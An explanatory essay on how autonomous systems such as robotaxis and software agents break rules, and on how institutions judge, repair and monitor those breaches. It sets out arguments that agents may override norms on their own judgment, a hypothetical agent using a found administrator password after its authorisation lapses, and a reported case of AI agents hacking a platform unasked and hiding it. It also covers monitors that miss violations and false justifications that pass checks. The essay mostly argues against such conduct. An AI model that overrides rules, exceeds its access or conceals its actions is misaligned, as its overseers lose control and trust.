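| Unintentional violation | Excuse | Indifferent | Avoids it | None | Milder response, and clearer information about the rule |

Most of these columns describe attitudes, which makes them awkward to apply to machines. In the trolling example, the car's owner wants to show off, while the car just has a setting. Slavkovik and colleagues partly avoid the problem by relying on what the agent declares, for instance that it is protesting and accepts the penalty. An institution can check whether someone made such a declaration, but the declaration means little if the penalty falls on somebody else, as when a program prints that it accepts a fine its operator will pay.

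They borrow a test from the moral philosopher Bernard Gert to sort justified violations from unjustified ones. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial, reasonable people would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. They put both the guide dog and the emergency robotaxi in the top class. The guide dog clearly belongs there, but the robotaxi is more doubtful because a reasonable person might prefer that it pull over and call an ambulance.

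### The speeding robotaxi, step by step

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure with two separate sets of rules. The normative system N determines which norms apply, which norm takes precedence when they conflict, and what counts as a violation. The enforcement policy P sets the sanction for each type of violation and determines which arguments the institution accepts.

Suppose that a robotaxi drives at 70 km/h in a 50 zone with a passenger who has collapsed.

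1. The institution opens a case for the event e. The case records who did what and when, the context, the evidence, an account of what happened, and any argument in the agent's defence.
2. It works out which duties apply. With C for the relevant context, such as the place and the kind of vehicle, the set of applicable duties is I = Detach(N, C). Suppose the traffic code exempts ambulances but not taxis. The limit then applies to the robotaxi.
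3. It compares the conduct with those duties. B = Breach(e, I) is the set of duties broken. If B were empty, the case would close as compliant, but here it contains the speed limit.
4. It looks for gaps. If the file holds a speed reading and no reason, the institution asks for one, and the operator replies that the car was heading for the nearest hospital. The institution adds this to the file and notes why. If the context has changed, it repeats the second and third steps.
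5. It validates the argument. At a minimum, the argument must be relevant to the breach, fit the recorded account, and not conflict with highly reliable evidence (how monitors obtain such evidence is a separate problem).
6. It checks whether P permits a waiver. Suppose P waives the fine in medical emergencies for speeds up to 20 km/h over the limit. The robotaxi just qualifies.

The waiver therefore has four conditions:

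waive ≡ (B ≠ ∅) ∧ (reason = justification) ∧ (justification validated) ∧ (waiver permitted under P).

The file now has the status "breached, waived" and the type "exception". The company pays no fine, but the breach stays on record.

If the car had been going 75, P would not have permitted a waiver, and the case would have gone to a classifier. The classifier checks for a valid excuse, then a declared protest, then signs of trolling, and labels everything else a direct violation. The case would be in the same class as that of the robotaxi that sped to save time, even though the operator told the truth about a real emergency.

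A reasonable mistake causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the passenger was only asleep, and the car's software mistook this for a collapse. Reliable evidence contradicts the justification, so the case becomes a direct violation. Most people would excuse such a mistake, but the procedure classifies excused cases as unintentional, and the speeding was deliberate. The typology needs a category for violations that are both deliberate and excusable.

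### Why the rules and the enforcement policy are separate

Legislators could instead write "except in a medical emergency" into the speed limit. If the institution accepted that there was an emergency, B would be empty and the file would show no breach. Slavkovik and colleagues keep N and P separate so that breaches remain visible even when the institution waives the sanction.

This has practical advantages. If one robotaxi company claims ten times as many emergencies as its competitors, the record of waived breaches will show it. Officials can tighten the conditions for a waiver without changing the limit for everyone else, and pedestrians can go on assuming that the limit is 50. The disadvantage is that somebody who did the right thing has a violation on file and depends on an official to waive the penalty. The table also fits the procedure badly here, because in the table an agent with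 a justification expects the norm not to be applied, whereas the procedure finds that the norm applied and the agent broke it.

Slavkovik and colleagues have not built or tested the design, and they argue that they would have learned no more about its weaknesses from a toy system in a narrow domain than they did from analysis. But giving several officials the same case files would show whether they choose the same types. The design also assumes that the institution does not err, so the robotaxi's operator has no way to appeal. It covers only a single normative system, so it could not handle the dispute over Perplexity's shopping assistant, where the user permitted what Amazon forbade. It also leaves out whistleblowing, which Slavkovik and colleagues consider too specific to privacy for a general design.

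### California's safety exception

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires makers of driverless cars to certify that the driving system is designed to handle "roadway situations" lawfully, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or elsewhere on the road. For example, a robotaxi designed to cross a double yellow line when that is the only way to avoid a fallen cyclist is consistent with the certificate.

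The exception applies to the manufacturer's duty to certify a design and leaves the traffic rule against crossing the line unchanged. An officer who saw the manoeuvre could therefore still find a violation and would have to decide whether it was worth reporting. In the terms of Slavkovik and colleagues, California has put an exception into the norm that binds the manufacturer and has left any leniency under the traffic rule to those who enforce it.

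The exception may not cover the robotaxi with the sick passenger. A collapse inside the car is not obviously a roadway situation. Speeding may also be unnecessary, since the California DMV requires driverless cars to have a link for seeking help from remote staff, who could call an ambulance. The exception refers to the safety of occupants "and/or" other road users, so it is unclear whether the car may make its passenger safer by putting people outside at greater risk. Read literally, the exception would justify a large risk to a cyclist for a small gain in the passenger's safety, which the regulators can hardly have intended.

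A California DMV provision for driverless trucks is stricter about motives. If a detour takes a truck off its approved route, it may use an alternative route only where it has to keep moving for safety, and not "for a commercial reason". This excludes the excuse a haulage company would be most tempted to use. But keeping a truck moving usually serves both safety and commerce, so somebody has to judge which one made the move necessary.

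### The case for letting machines break rules

Slavkovik and colleagues believe that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. They cite Singh and Singh, who go further and argue that an agent has a duty to violate a norm when following it would damage the value the norm is meant to protect. The argument is that rules serve purposes, that following a rule can defeat its purpose in cases nobody foresaw, and that a capable agent can recognise such cases. It seems to follow that the agent should then break the rule to serve the rule's purpose.

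The first premise is true, but a rule's purposes can include predictability. Suppose a pedestrian sees a car 60 metres away and needs four seconds to cross. At the 50 km/h limit, the car takes 4.3 seconds to reach her, so she has time, but at 70 km/h it takes only 3.1. The car may have correctly determined that the road was dry and its brakes were good, but she relied on the limit when she stepped out. An agent that checks only whether speeding is safe on this stretch of road ignores the predictability that the limit is also meant to provide.

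Rules can give bad results in situations their makers did not foresee. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that people can list every desirable and undesirable situation only in small, controlled environments. But when a rule lacks an exception, an agent may not be able to tell whether its makers overlooked the case or decided against exempting it. Legislators know that people fall ill in taxis. If they exempted only ambulances from a traffic rule, they may have considered taxis and left them out because ambulances have sirens and trained drivers. An agent that treats every missing exception as a mistake will overrule some deliberate choices, and it has a reason to assume a mistake whenever a rule keeps it from finishing its task.

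Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Being right in most cases is not enough when real exceptions are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one ride in 10,000 involves a medical emergency, that the car detects 99% of them, and that it raises a false alarm on one ordinary ride in 1,000. Over a million rides, it would speed for 99 real emergencies and about 1,000 false ones, so more than nine in ten of its speeding trips would involve no emergency. Passengers who were late for a flight would soon learn to fake symptoms, which would add to the false alarms.

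Slavkovik and colleagues describe how an agent could weigh its reasons, using a model from the philosopher Chris Tucker. For options a and b, let J(a, b) be the weight of the reasons in favour of choosing a rather than b, and R(a, b) the weight of the reasons against choosing b rather than a. The agent may choose a over b if J(a, b) ≥ R(b, a), and it must do so if R(a, b) > J(b, a). Using two weights lets reasons support an option without ruling out the alternative.

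In their worked example, a user of the social media platform compares open protest with obedience. The benefits to public health, the chance of reform and the value of acting openly give J(protest, obey) = 8, against R(obey, protest) = 3, so protest is acceptable. Protest is also required, because R(protest, obey) = 5 exceeds J(obey, protest) = 4. But they chose the weights by hand, and the second margin is only one point. If respect for the general habit of compliance counted for 3 towards obeying instead of 2, the two values would be equal at 5 and obedience would also be acceptable. The model makes an agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but an agent that slightly overrates its own reasons can still reach the wrong answer.

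Greater capability does not remove this problem, because an agent that is good at finding sound reasons is also good at finding reasons that only seem sound. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* describes a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by roughly 700 OpenAI agents in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, nobody had asked the agents to do this. The agents sometimes tried to hide what they had done, which is typical of a direct violation in the typology above and leaves no justification for anyone to check.

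Even when an agent gives its reasons, an institution may be unable to test them. When it launched a transparency project in November, Microsoft (2026) stated that existing controls cannot independently verify models' accounts of their own behaviour. Microsoft was promoting its own security work, but this limitation is serious for the procedure described above. At the minimum standard of validation, an argument passes if it is relevant and consistent and no reliable evidence contradicts it, so a well-made false story could pass. Hospital records can confirm or refute a robotaxi's emergency, but a software agent's claim that it copied a database to protect the customer may have no outside evidence to support it.

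The argument therefore justifies only limited exceptions. It is strongest where outsiders can check the reason for the exception, a mistake would do little damage, and nobody else is relying on the rule. The guide dog meets these conditions, since anyone at the crossing can see the car, and a needless refusal delays its user by only a few seconds. The speeding robotaxi meets only the first condition, because a mistake could do serious damage and other road users rely on the speed limit.

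Slavkovik and colleagues also argue that a digital platform can easily regiment a norm, making violations impossible, rather than enforce it. Regimenting the rule would have silenced the activists, and the platform would have lost a sign that the rule was bad. This is a good reason to leave people room to disobey, but it does not show that software agents need the same room, because they can report a bad rule without breaking it.

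### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed a much stricter approach for its own models. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026, requires a model to fail a task if it cannot complete it without breaking a rule, Digital Trends reports. According to Reuters, any violation of the code counts as a failure, which is meant to address the concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a job.

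*Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises human control requirements that do not allow an agent to decide that a limit should not apply in a particular case. A model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must not escalate its access, get round restrictions in its environment, hide its actions from human auditors, or continue after its authorisation has expired. Operators and users can customise a model's behaviour but cannot override these requirements.

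Suppose a software agent has to renew a website's security certificate before midnight, but its authorisation runs out at eleven, before it finishes. It finds an administrator's password in a file it can read. Under the draft, it must stop, even if the site goes down overnight. Under the approach of Slavkovik and colleagues, it could use the password, announce what it had done and ask for a waiver. The site's owner might well have preferred that. But an owner who finds the site down knows something went wrong and can fix it. If agents sometimes use passwords they find, their owners can no longer tell from the agents' permissions what they will do.

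The draft does allow exceptions and judgement elsewhere. When a request might contribute to harm, a model should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, Help Net Security reports. The draft bans offensive hacking but can permit authorised defensive work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. People wrote that exception in advance, and it depends on authorisation, so the model does not invent it during the task. The code also ranks above the operator's policies, which rank above the user's instructions, so a model can refuse a user's instruction that conflicts with the code. If the same principles governed robots, they would probably let the guide dog stay on the kerb but not let the robotaxi speed.

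Microsoft accepts that this involves a trade-off. The draft, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*, commits the company to useful and safe systems "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability". It is unknown whether training on the code will make models behave this way, because Microsoft had not trained any model on it when the draft came out. The public consultation lasted six weeks, until late October. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. No revised version appears to have come out by early December.

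Failing the task rather than breaking a rule is a sensible default when someone with the authority to make an exception can step in. The certificate's owner could have extended the agent's authorisation at eleven if the agent had been able to reach her. This default is hardest to defend when nobody can answer in time and stopping is dangerous, for example if a robotaxi's passenger collapses in a long tunnel with no signal. A developer can prepare for some of these cases by deciding beforehand what the car should do and having a regulator approve it, so that the car would be following a rule if it sped up.

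## What is owed once a duty has been broken

Developers also have to decide what an autonomous system should do after it has broken a rule, with or without a good reason. Suppose a fire official closes some streets to robotaxis, and a car drives in anyway because its software misread the map. The rule "do not enter the closed zone" no longer helps the car choose what to do next. In the transition-system model of norms, every path still open to the car includes the entry, so all of them belong to V, the set of violating paths. The car could block a fire hydrant, drive over a hose or ask a remote employee for help. A program that only sorts paths into permitted and forbidden cannot rank these options.

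A rule against *being* in the zone is slightly more useful, because every further minute inside adds to the breach and gives the car a reason to leave. But it does not require the car to wait if a hose lies across the exit, or to tell anyone where it is. Those requirements have to come from secondary duties, which arise because somebody has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: someone who returns library books late must pay a fine, and someone who has hurt a friend should apologise. Such duties are easy to state in English, but logicians have found them surprisingly hard to formalise.

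### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Jones does not go. The story is consistent, but formalizing it in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, produces a contradiction. The same problem arises with a robotaxi. Let e mean that the car enters the closed zone and r that it reports an entry.

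1. The car ought not to enter: O(¬e).
2. It ought to be that, if the car does not enter, it does not report an entry: O(¬e → ¬r). (A false report would send staff looking for a car that is not there.)
3. If the car enters, it ought to report an entry: e → O(r).
4. The car enters: e.

Standard deontic logic includes a principle called K, O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then K and ordinary logic are enough to derive that q ought to be the case too.

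5. O(¬e → ¬r) → (O(¬e) → O(¬r)), by K.
6. O(¬e) → O(¬r), from 2 and 5.
7. O(¬r), from 1 and 6. The car has a duty not to report.
8. O(r), from 3 and 4. The car has a duty to report.
9. O(r) ∧ O(¬r), from 7 and 8.

Standard deontic logic also has an axiom, D, ¬(O(p) ∧ O(¬p)), which rules out conflicting duties, and line 9 contradicts it. The contradiction seems to come from line 7, because a duty not to report makes sense for a car that stayed outside, but the logic has applied it to a car that went in.

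Some quick fixes fail, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction but leaves the two conflicting duties, and the remaining logic then implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting premise 3 as O(e → r), in the same form as premise 2, removes the conflict, but premise 3 then follows from premise 1 alone. If the car ought not to enter, it stays out in every acceptable situation, and any statement beginning "if it enters" is true there. O(e → h), where h means that the car hides its entry, follows for the same reason, so formulas of this form can't tell the car whether to report its entry or hide it.

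Many logicians have tried instead to assign times to the duties, so that when the car enters, the duty not to report ends and the duty to report begins. This works for the car above, but not for an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, adapted from Prakken and Sergot. A neighbourhood ought to have no dogs, and if it has no dogs, it ought to have no signs warning of dogs. If it does have dogs, it ought to have signs. Nothing in this example happens in sequence, so assigning times doesn't help. It also fails when a robotaxi is sliding on ice towards the closed zone and ought to warn the firefighters before it enters, because the secondary duty then comes before the violation. The philosopher Thomason argues that nobody has found a definitive solution since 1963 because the paradox combines several problems that need separate solutions.

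### Ranking the outcomes

One approach treats conditional obligation as a basic notion that does not break down into an "if" and an "ought". O(r/e) means that r is obligatory given e, and it is true if r holds in all the best outcomes in which e holds. An unconditional duty is whatever holds in the best outcomes overall. For the robotaxi, the outcomes might rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. The car stays out and reports nothing.
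2. It stays out but reports an entry.
3. It enters and reports it.
4. It enters and does not report it.

The best outcome overall has no entry, so O(¬e) is true. The best outcome without an entry has no report, which gives O(¬r/¬e), and the best outcome with an entry has a report, which gives O(r/e). The car's actual entry does not change the ranking, so all four original statements can be true together. The best outcome overall also has no report, so O(¬r) is still true, but it doesn't contradict O(r/e).

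The disadvantage is that the car still has no plain duty to report. That would require a step from e and O(r/e) to O(r), which logicians call factual detachment, and allowing it without restriction would bring the contradiction back. It would also create strange duties. Suppose a car is under the sensible rule that if it enters, it ought to enter at walking pace. If the car predicts that it will enter, even though it could still brake, factual detachment would give it a duty to enter at walking pace, which it can fulfil only by entering. This is a version of Forrester's paradox, in which a murderer ought to kill gently. Other logicians keep factual detachment and reject the step that led to line 7. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that each of the two kinds of conditional obligation has virtues but captures only part of what "ought" means.

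The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, for instance because nobody can change it any more. While a car can still brake, the prediction that it will enter does not give it a duty to report. That duty begins once the car has crossed the line, because its entry is then settled. A program could apply this rule by deleting the outcomes that are no longer possible and choosing the best of the rest, here the third. But every remaining outcome includes the entry, so the ranking no longer reflects the duty to stay out. The program therefore needs a separate record of the violation, such as the operator Mellema and Dignum designed, which stays true after the violation has occurred.

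### Reparation chains

*Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) puts the duties themselves in order. The norm a ⊗ b ⊗ c requires the agent to do a. If the agent fails to do a, it must do b, which repairs the failure, and if it also fails to do b, it must do c. The symbol ⊗ resembles "or", but the order matters. In ordinary logic, "a, or if not a then b" is equivalent to "a or b", which does not express the preference for a.

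Their system combines norms into chains. If one norm requires a and another requires b when a fails, the system merges them into a ⊗ b. Premises 1 and 3 of the robotaxi example therefore become ¬e ⊗ r. Premise 2 becomes a norm that applies only if the car has actually stayed out. Once the car has entered, that norm does not apply, so the duty not to report does not follow.

A chain gives three degrees of compliance, which Governatori and Rotolo call ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal:

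- **Full compliance:** the agent does a, or the norm does not apply.
- **Compliance by reparation:** the agent fails to do a but does something later in the chain.
- **Non-compliance:** the agent fails to do anything in the chain.

When several norms apply, an agent's overall result is its worst result on any one of them. An agent that complies fully with nine norms and fails every step of a tenth is therefore non-compliant.

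*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) uses such chains in Regorous, a program that checks a company's procedures against regulations. In one of its rules, a restaurant licensed to sell alcohol must display its licence or, failing that, pay a fine. In a trial on the complaints section of an Australian telecommunications code, Regorous found breaches that the company's own analysts had not noticed. Checking the largest procedure, which had 41 tasks, took about 40 seconds. Chains are therefore practical for real regulations, although people had to translate the section into 176 rules by hand. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) describes similar ordered lists in a machine-readable format for legal texts.

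The merging step wrongly treats every duty that arises from a violation as a repair of that violation. If a robotaxi enters a closed zone and injures a firefighter, it ought to report the injury, but the report does not repair the violation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) accepts that some duties that arise from a violation may not legally compensate for it. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to mark which of these duties count as repairs. Otherwise, a program might classify the car as compliant because it reported the injury.

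### California's emergency zones

AB 1777's two-minute rule for emergency zones took effect on 1 July 2026. The deadline applies to the company's instruction to its fleet, so a company that sends the instruction in time has met this duty even if one of its cars is stuck in the zone for another ten minutes. The wording seems deliberate. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department aligned its definition of the area with the statute and had received comments that the draft demanded more than the statute did.

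The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also covers cars that are still in the way. An official near the car must be able to reach the company's remote staff within 30 seconds. Staff must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. The DMV may also suspend the permit of a company that breaks the rules, normally after 30 days' written notice. The company must then stop deploying the affected cars until the DMV verifies that the company has described how it addressed the problem.

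The rules do not present these duties as a chain, but one can arrange them as one:

direct the fleet within two minutes ⊗ stop or move the car as the official asks ⊗ stop deploying the affected cars after a suspension.

Suppose a fire official sends a message at 14:00 to close the streets around a burning warehouse, and a robotaxi is standing in front of a hydrant.

| What the company does | Result under the chain |
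|---|---|
| Directs its fleet at 14:01 | Full compliance |
| Directs its fleet at 14:05, but moves the car at 14:03 when a firefighter asks | Compliance by reparation |
| Sends no direction and ignores the firefighter, but stops deploying its cars when the DMV suspends its permit | Compliance by reparation |
| Sends no direction, ignores the firefighter and keeps deploying its cars during the suspension | Non-compliance |

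The third result is too generous. The company did nothing during the fire, and keeping its cars off the road weeks later does not help the firefighters who needed the hydrant then. Governatori mentions a stricter definition, under which making up for a failed repair does not repair the original violation. Under that definition the company is non-compliant, which is more sensible for emergencies.

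The second result is also more lenient than the law. Nothing in the deployment rules lets a company make up for a late direction by moving the car, and breaking any of the rules is a ground for suspension. The company's staff must be able to move the car even when the direction was on time, so their duty does not depend on a violation. The chain describes well what should happen next at each stage of the emergency, but a lawyer could not use it to work out whether the company has broken the law.

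### Five kinds of secondary duty

An agent that has broken a duty often owes several things at once, and a single chain of fallbacks does not express this well. Governatori's definition of compensation allows for several obligations by attaching a set of duties to a violation. The agent has made up for the violation only if it has met each duty in the set or made up for breaking that duty.

Suppose a company's software agent deletes a customer's records by mistake while clearing out old files. Five kinds of secondary duties follow: stopping, making safe, disclosing, preserving evidence and undoing. The same five apply in the case of a robotaxi in a closed zone. In law these duties fall on the company, but the developer can design the agent to carry out many of them.

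**Stopping** means ending the violation, which may require action. The software agent should cancel the rest of its deletion job, including any scheduled deletions. A robotaxi that halts in the closed zone is still breaking a duty to keep out, so it should normally leave. If the company has missed the two-minute deadline, it should presumably still send the direction, because firefighters need the streets clear at 14:05 as much as at 14:02. Governatori calls a duty that still applies after it has been broken "perdurant". In the Australian code, for example, a company must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days, and must still do so if it misses the deadline. Of the 90 duties in the complaints section that required a company to achieve something, he classified only five as ending when the company broke them.

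**Making safe** means preventing further harm. The software agent could pause the routine that overwrites old backups, since one of them may hold the last copy of the customer's records. It could also warn other programs not to treat the missing records as closed accounts. For driverless cars, the California DMV requires companies to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure, including moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes where practicable. Making safe can conflict with stopping the violation. If a hose lies across the only exit, the car should stay in the zone until a firefighter directs it, even though staying prolongs the violation.

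**Disclosing** means telling those who need to know. The customer needs to know which records are gone, and the operator also needs to know which command deleted them and which backups remain. The agent may be the only one with this information. Developers have begun to train models to report their own violations. Companies have disclosure duties too. When a California police officer issues a notice of a traffic violation by a driverless car, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

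**Preserving evidence** is partly a duty not to act. The software agent must not delete any of its own command history, even if its task was to remove old files. California requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format, and the data must be kept for three years. This rule does not apply when a robotaxi enters a closed zone without hitting anything, so a company that wants to know why the car went in needs a broader rule of its own.

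**Undoing** means restoring what the violation changed, as far as possible. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system for checking and repairing workflows that AI models have written. The system saves a restore point only after a check has found no violations. If it cannot find an acceptable repair within a fixed number of attempts, it returns to the last restore point. It then runs routines that reverse the effects of later steps, for example by cancelling an order, and keeps a record of those steps in an unalterable log for auditors. Without such a record, undoing can destroy evidence. If the company restores a backup over the damaged database, for example, it may erase traces of what the agent did, so it should copy the damaged database first.

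The proof that *Mnemosyne* can return to a valid state relies on routines that reverse each effect. No routine can restore records that have no backup, or make a competitor forget a file it has already read. Even when a backup exists, if it dates from midnight, the customer loses whatever she added that morning. Compensation may then have to replace restoration. Similarly, a robotaxi can end its violation by leaving the zone, but it cannot give the firefighters back the minutes they lost.

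The response can also depend on whether the agent undoes the damage in time. In Mellema and Dignum's example of littering in a plaza, the repair is picking up the rubbish. A second norm gives the agent a few time steps to do so and imposes a fine only if it does not. A similar rule could require the company to pay the customer unless it restores the deleted records within a day.

A justification or an excuse does not cancel these duties. A robotaxi that swerves into a closed zone to avoid a cyclist may have done the right thing, but the firefighters still need to know it is there.

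### Does a fallback permit the violation?

If a developer tells a car what to do after entering a closed zone, the instruction may seem to permit entry. Governatori and Rotolo concede that a norm with a fallback can look like a choice, "do x or you will be sanctioned", to the person who has to follow it, and that even the second option can be acceptable. Suppose driving through the zone saves six minutes and reporting the entry has no drawback. A route planner that accepts any plan classified as compliant, including plans that comply only through reparation, will send the car through the zone and have it file an accurate report.

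Governatori and Rotolo reply that a norm remains in force when somebody violates it, and they find it odd to say that breaking an obligation cancels it. The fallback neither cancels nor overrides the original duty. In the chain ¬e ⊗ r, the report repairs the entry but does not make it permissible. The ranking of outcomes supports the same conclusion, since entering and reporting it is still worse than staying out and reporting nothing. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a manager ought to review a budget, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. Holding it back is then right, but it does not count as reviewing it.

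This reply is correct about what the norms require, but a program may still treat the fallback as an option. If the planner counts an entry as equal to four minutes of delay, the car will enter to save six. The secondary duty then works like a fine that people treat as a price. A developer can avoid this by making the planner rank plans by degree of compliance first and use travel time only to break ties. The car will then take a ten-minute detour rather than enter and report, and it will use the fallback only when no fully compliant plan is left.

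Such a strict order would also make the car take an hour's detour to avoid a trivial breach. If some breaches are worth committing, people can write exceptions for them in advance, so the planner does not have to weigh breaches against travel time.

Leaving out the secondary duties would not make the car safer. It could still enter the zone by mistake, through a bad map or a late message, and it would then have no instructions for getting out of the firefighters' way.

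## How violations are detected

A regulator can act only on violations it learns about, and a robotaxi can report entering a closed zone only if its software registers the entry. In San Bruno, two officers happened to be watching the intersection, but most of what autonomous systems do has no such witness. Detection therefore depends on monitors, which are the people, devices and programs that check conduct against norms.

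### What a monitor can distinguish

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives the example of a ring road with a 60 mph limit, where cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. A speed camera registers only whether a car is going faster than 70.

| Car's speed | Camera reading | Under the 60 mph limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 or less | Compliance |
| 70 | 70 or less | Violation |
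| 80 | Over 70 | Violation |

The camera gives the same reading for the cars at 60 and 70, although only the first obeys the limit of 60. Any system of fines has to rely on that reading, so it must either fine both drivers, including the one who complied, or fine neither. Nobody can use this camera to enforce the limit, however high the fine.

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this into a definition. R is again the set of all runs, the possible courses of events. A monitor m assigns to each run r a set m(r), which contains every run that might have occurred as far as the monitor's observations go. If N is the set of runs that comply with the norm, there are three possible results:

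- The monitor detects a violation if no run in m(r) complies: m(r) ∩ N = ∅.
- It detects compliance if every run in m(r) complies: m(r) ⊆ N.
- Otherwise the case stays undecided.

For the camera, m(60) = m(70) = {60, 70}, so the verdict is undecided, and m(80) = {80}, so the verdict is a violation. A perfect monitor has m(r) = {r} for every run r, and a useless one has m(r) = R for every run.

A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every violation. Soundness follows from the definition as long as m(r) always includes the actual run, because if every run in m(r) violates the norm, the actual one does too. A faulty camera that reads 80 for a car at 60 breaks this condition. Completeness is harder to achieve because it requires that no violating run ever looks like a compliant one.

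Several incomplete monitors can be complete when combined. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the narrow stretch at the same time. A monitor that checks only whether the left car got through first misses the case in which both cars enter and leave together. There are three ways to break the norm: the left car can enter while the right one is still waiting, the left car can enter while the right one is already there, or both can enter at once. A sensor for only one of these moves is incomplete, but sensors for all three together detect every violation. Formally, combining two monitors means intersecting their outputs, m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r), since a run remains possible only if neither monitor rules it out.

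Combining observations takes some coordination when the monitors belong to different organisations. In *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement*, Testerink (2017) considers smart roads, which send instructions to autonomous cars and check whether they comply. Such roads cross borders, and the companies that make the cars are unlikely to share their source code. A single central monitor could bring down the whole system if it failed, and privacy rules may forbid it from collecting every car's location. Local monitors avoid these problems, but each has only part of the evidence. For example, two cameras a mile apart can establish a car's average speed only if one passes its record to the other.

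Where better monitors are impossible or too expensive, Alechina and colleagues suggest enforcing a weaker norm that the monitor can always decide. Every violation of this substitute must also violate the original norm, and the substitute should miss as few of the original violations as possible. On the ring road, the best substitute is a ban on driving faster than 70, which misses the driver at 70 but avoids fining anyone who obeys the limit. On a long motorway, the authorities may be able to choose between enforcing the true limit in a few places with a few accurate cameras and enforcing a higher limit along the whole road with many crude ones.

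The general method uses two approximations of any condition φ. The inner one, φ⁻, covers only the observations that guarantee φ, and the outer one, φ⁺, covers every observation compatible with φ. Suppose that once c holds, an agent must bring about φ before the deadline d, or must avoid φ until d. The substitutes are

(c, O(φ), d) → (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻) and (c, F(φ), d) → (c⁻, F(φ⁻), d⁺).

Each change resolves a doubt in the agent's favour. A duty begins only when its condition certainly holds, counts as fulfilled if it may have been fulfilled, and becomes overdue only when its deadline has certainly passed. Suppose a log records times only to the minute, and an emergency official's message to a robotaxi company appears at 14:00. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet, so its deadline falls between 14:02:00 and 14:02:59. A direction logged at 14:02 may have been late, but the log is not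 precise enough to show whether it was. A program that checks the log should therefore find a violation only if the log shows no direction before 14:03.

This bias suits fines, because it never punishes the innocent. It suits safety reviews less well, because if a flag only leads an engineer to look at a recording, the operator may prefer to flag everything that might be a violation.

Alechina and colleagues think that agents need to know which norms are actually in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. If the speed limit is 60 but a camera can prove only violations above 70, the law still requires cars to stay within 60, so this argument doesn't justify a developer setting a car's maximum speed to 70. Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure separates the norms from the enforcement policy, so the camera's threshold of 70 belongs in the policy and the limit of 60 remains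 the norm.

### Traffic rules that a program can check

Before a program can check driving against traffic law, somebody has to state the law precisely. Many researchers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in this way and evaluated them on a public dataset. Metric temporal logic also has time limits. With m for an emergency official's message and d for the company's direction to its fleet, California's two-minute duty becomes

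always (m → within 120 seconds (d)).

A real-time monitor cannot check the next 120 seconds, so it checks past events. It reports a violation if a message arrived 120 seconds ago and no direction has followed.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, used metric temporal logic to design a monitor that runs inside the car. They found that 25 of the 49 provisions in the relevant chapter of China's traffic regulations concern how people drive motor vehicles. Eleven of these restrict speed, twelve restrict actions such as overtaking or turning round, four deal with right of way and three with distance, with some overlap. Each provision has a trigger, which tests whether the provision applies in the current situation. The monitor checks for a violation only when the trigger is satisfied.

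Some violations depend on what the car is about to do. When a car moves into the right-hand lane, its movements so far may not reveal whether it is changing lanes or beginning to overtake on the right. Yu and colleagues therefore give the monitor access to the car's own planned actions. In Bulling and colleagues' terms, the plan removes one of the two runs from m(r). Access to the plan also lets the monitor warn the driving system before the violation occurs. Yu and colleagues chose not to rely on predictions of what other drivers will do, because the monitor's verdict would then change whenever the predictions did.

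Unlike a police officer at the roadside, an onboard monitor relies on the car's own perception, so it cannot detect that the car has disobeyed a sign its cameras missed.

Vague rules are also hard to check. Chinese law requires drivers to keep a safe distance and not to "hinder" others, but does not define hindering. Yu and colleagues checked their rules against data from Chinese highways and intersections, and they discuss suitable thresholds based on how people in the data drove. A threshold gives the program a definite number, but taking it from ordinary driving partly makes common practice the standard, so if most drivers follow too closely, the monitor will not flag tailgating.

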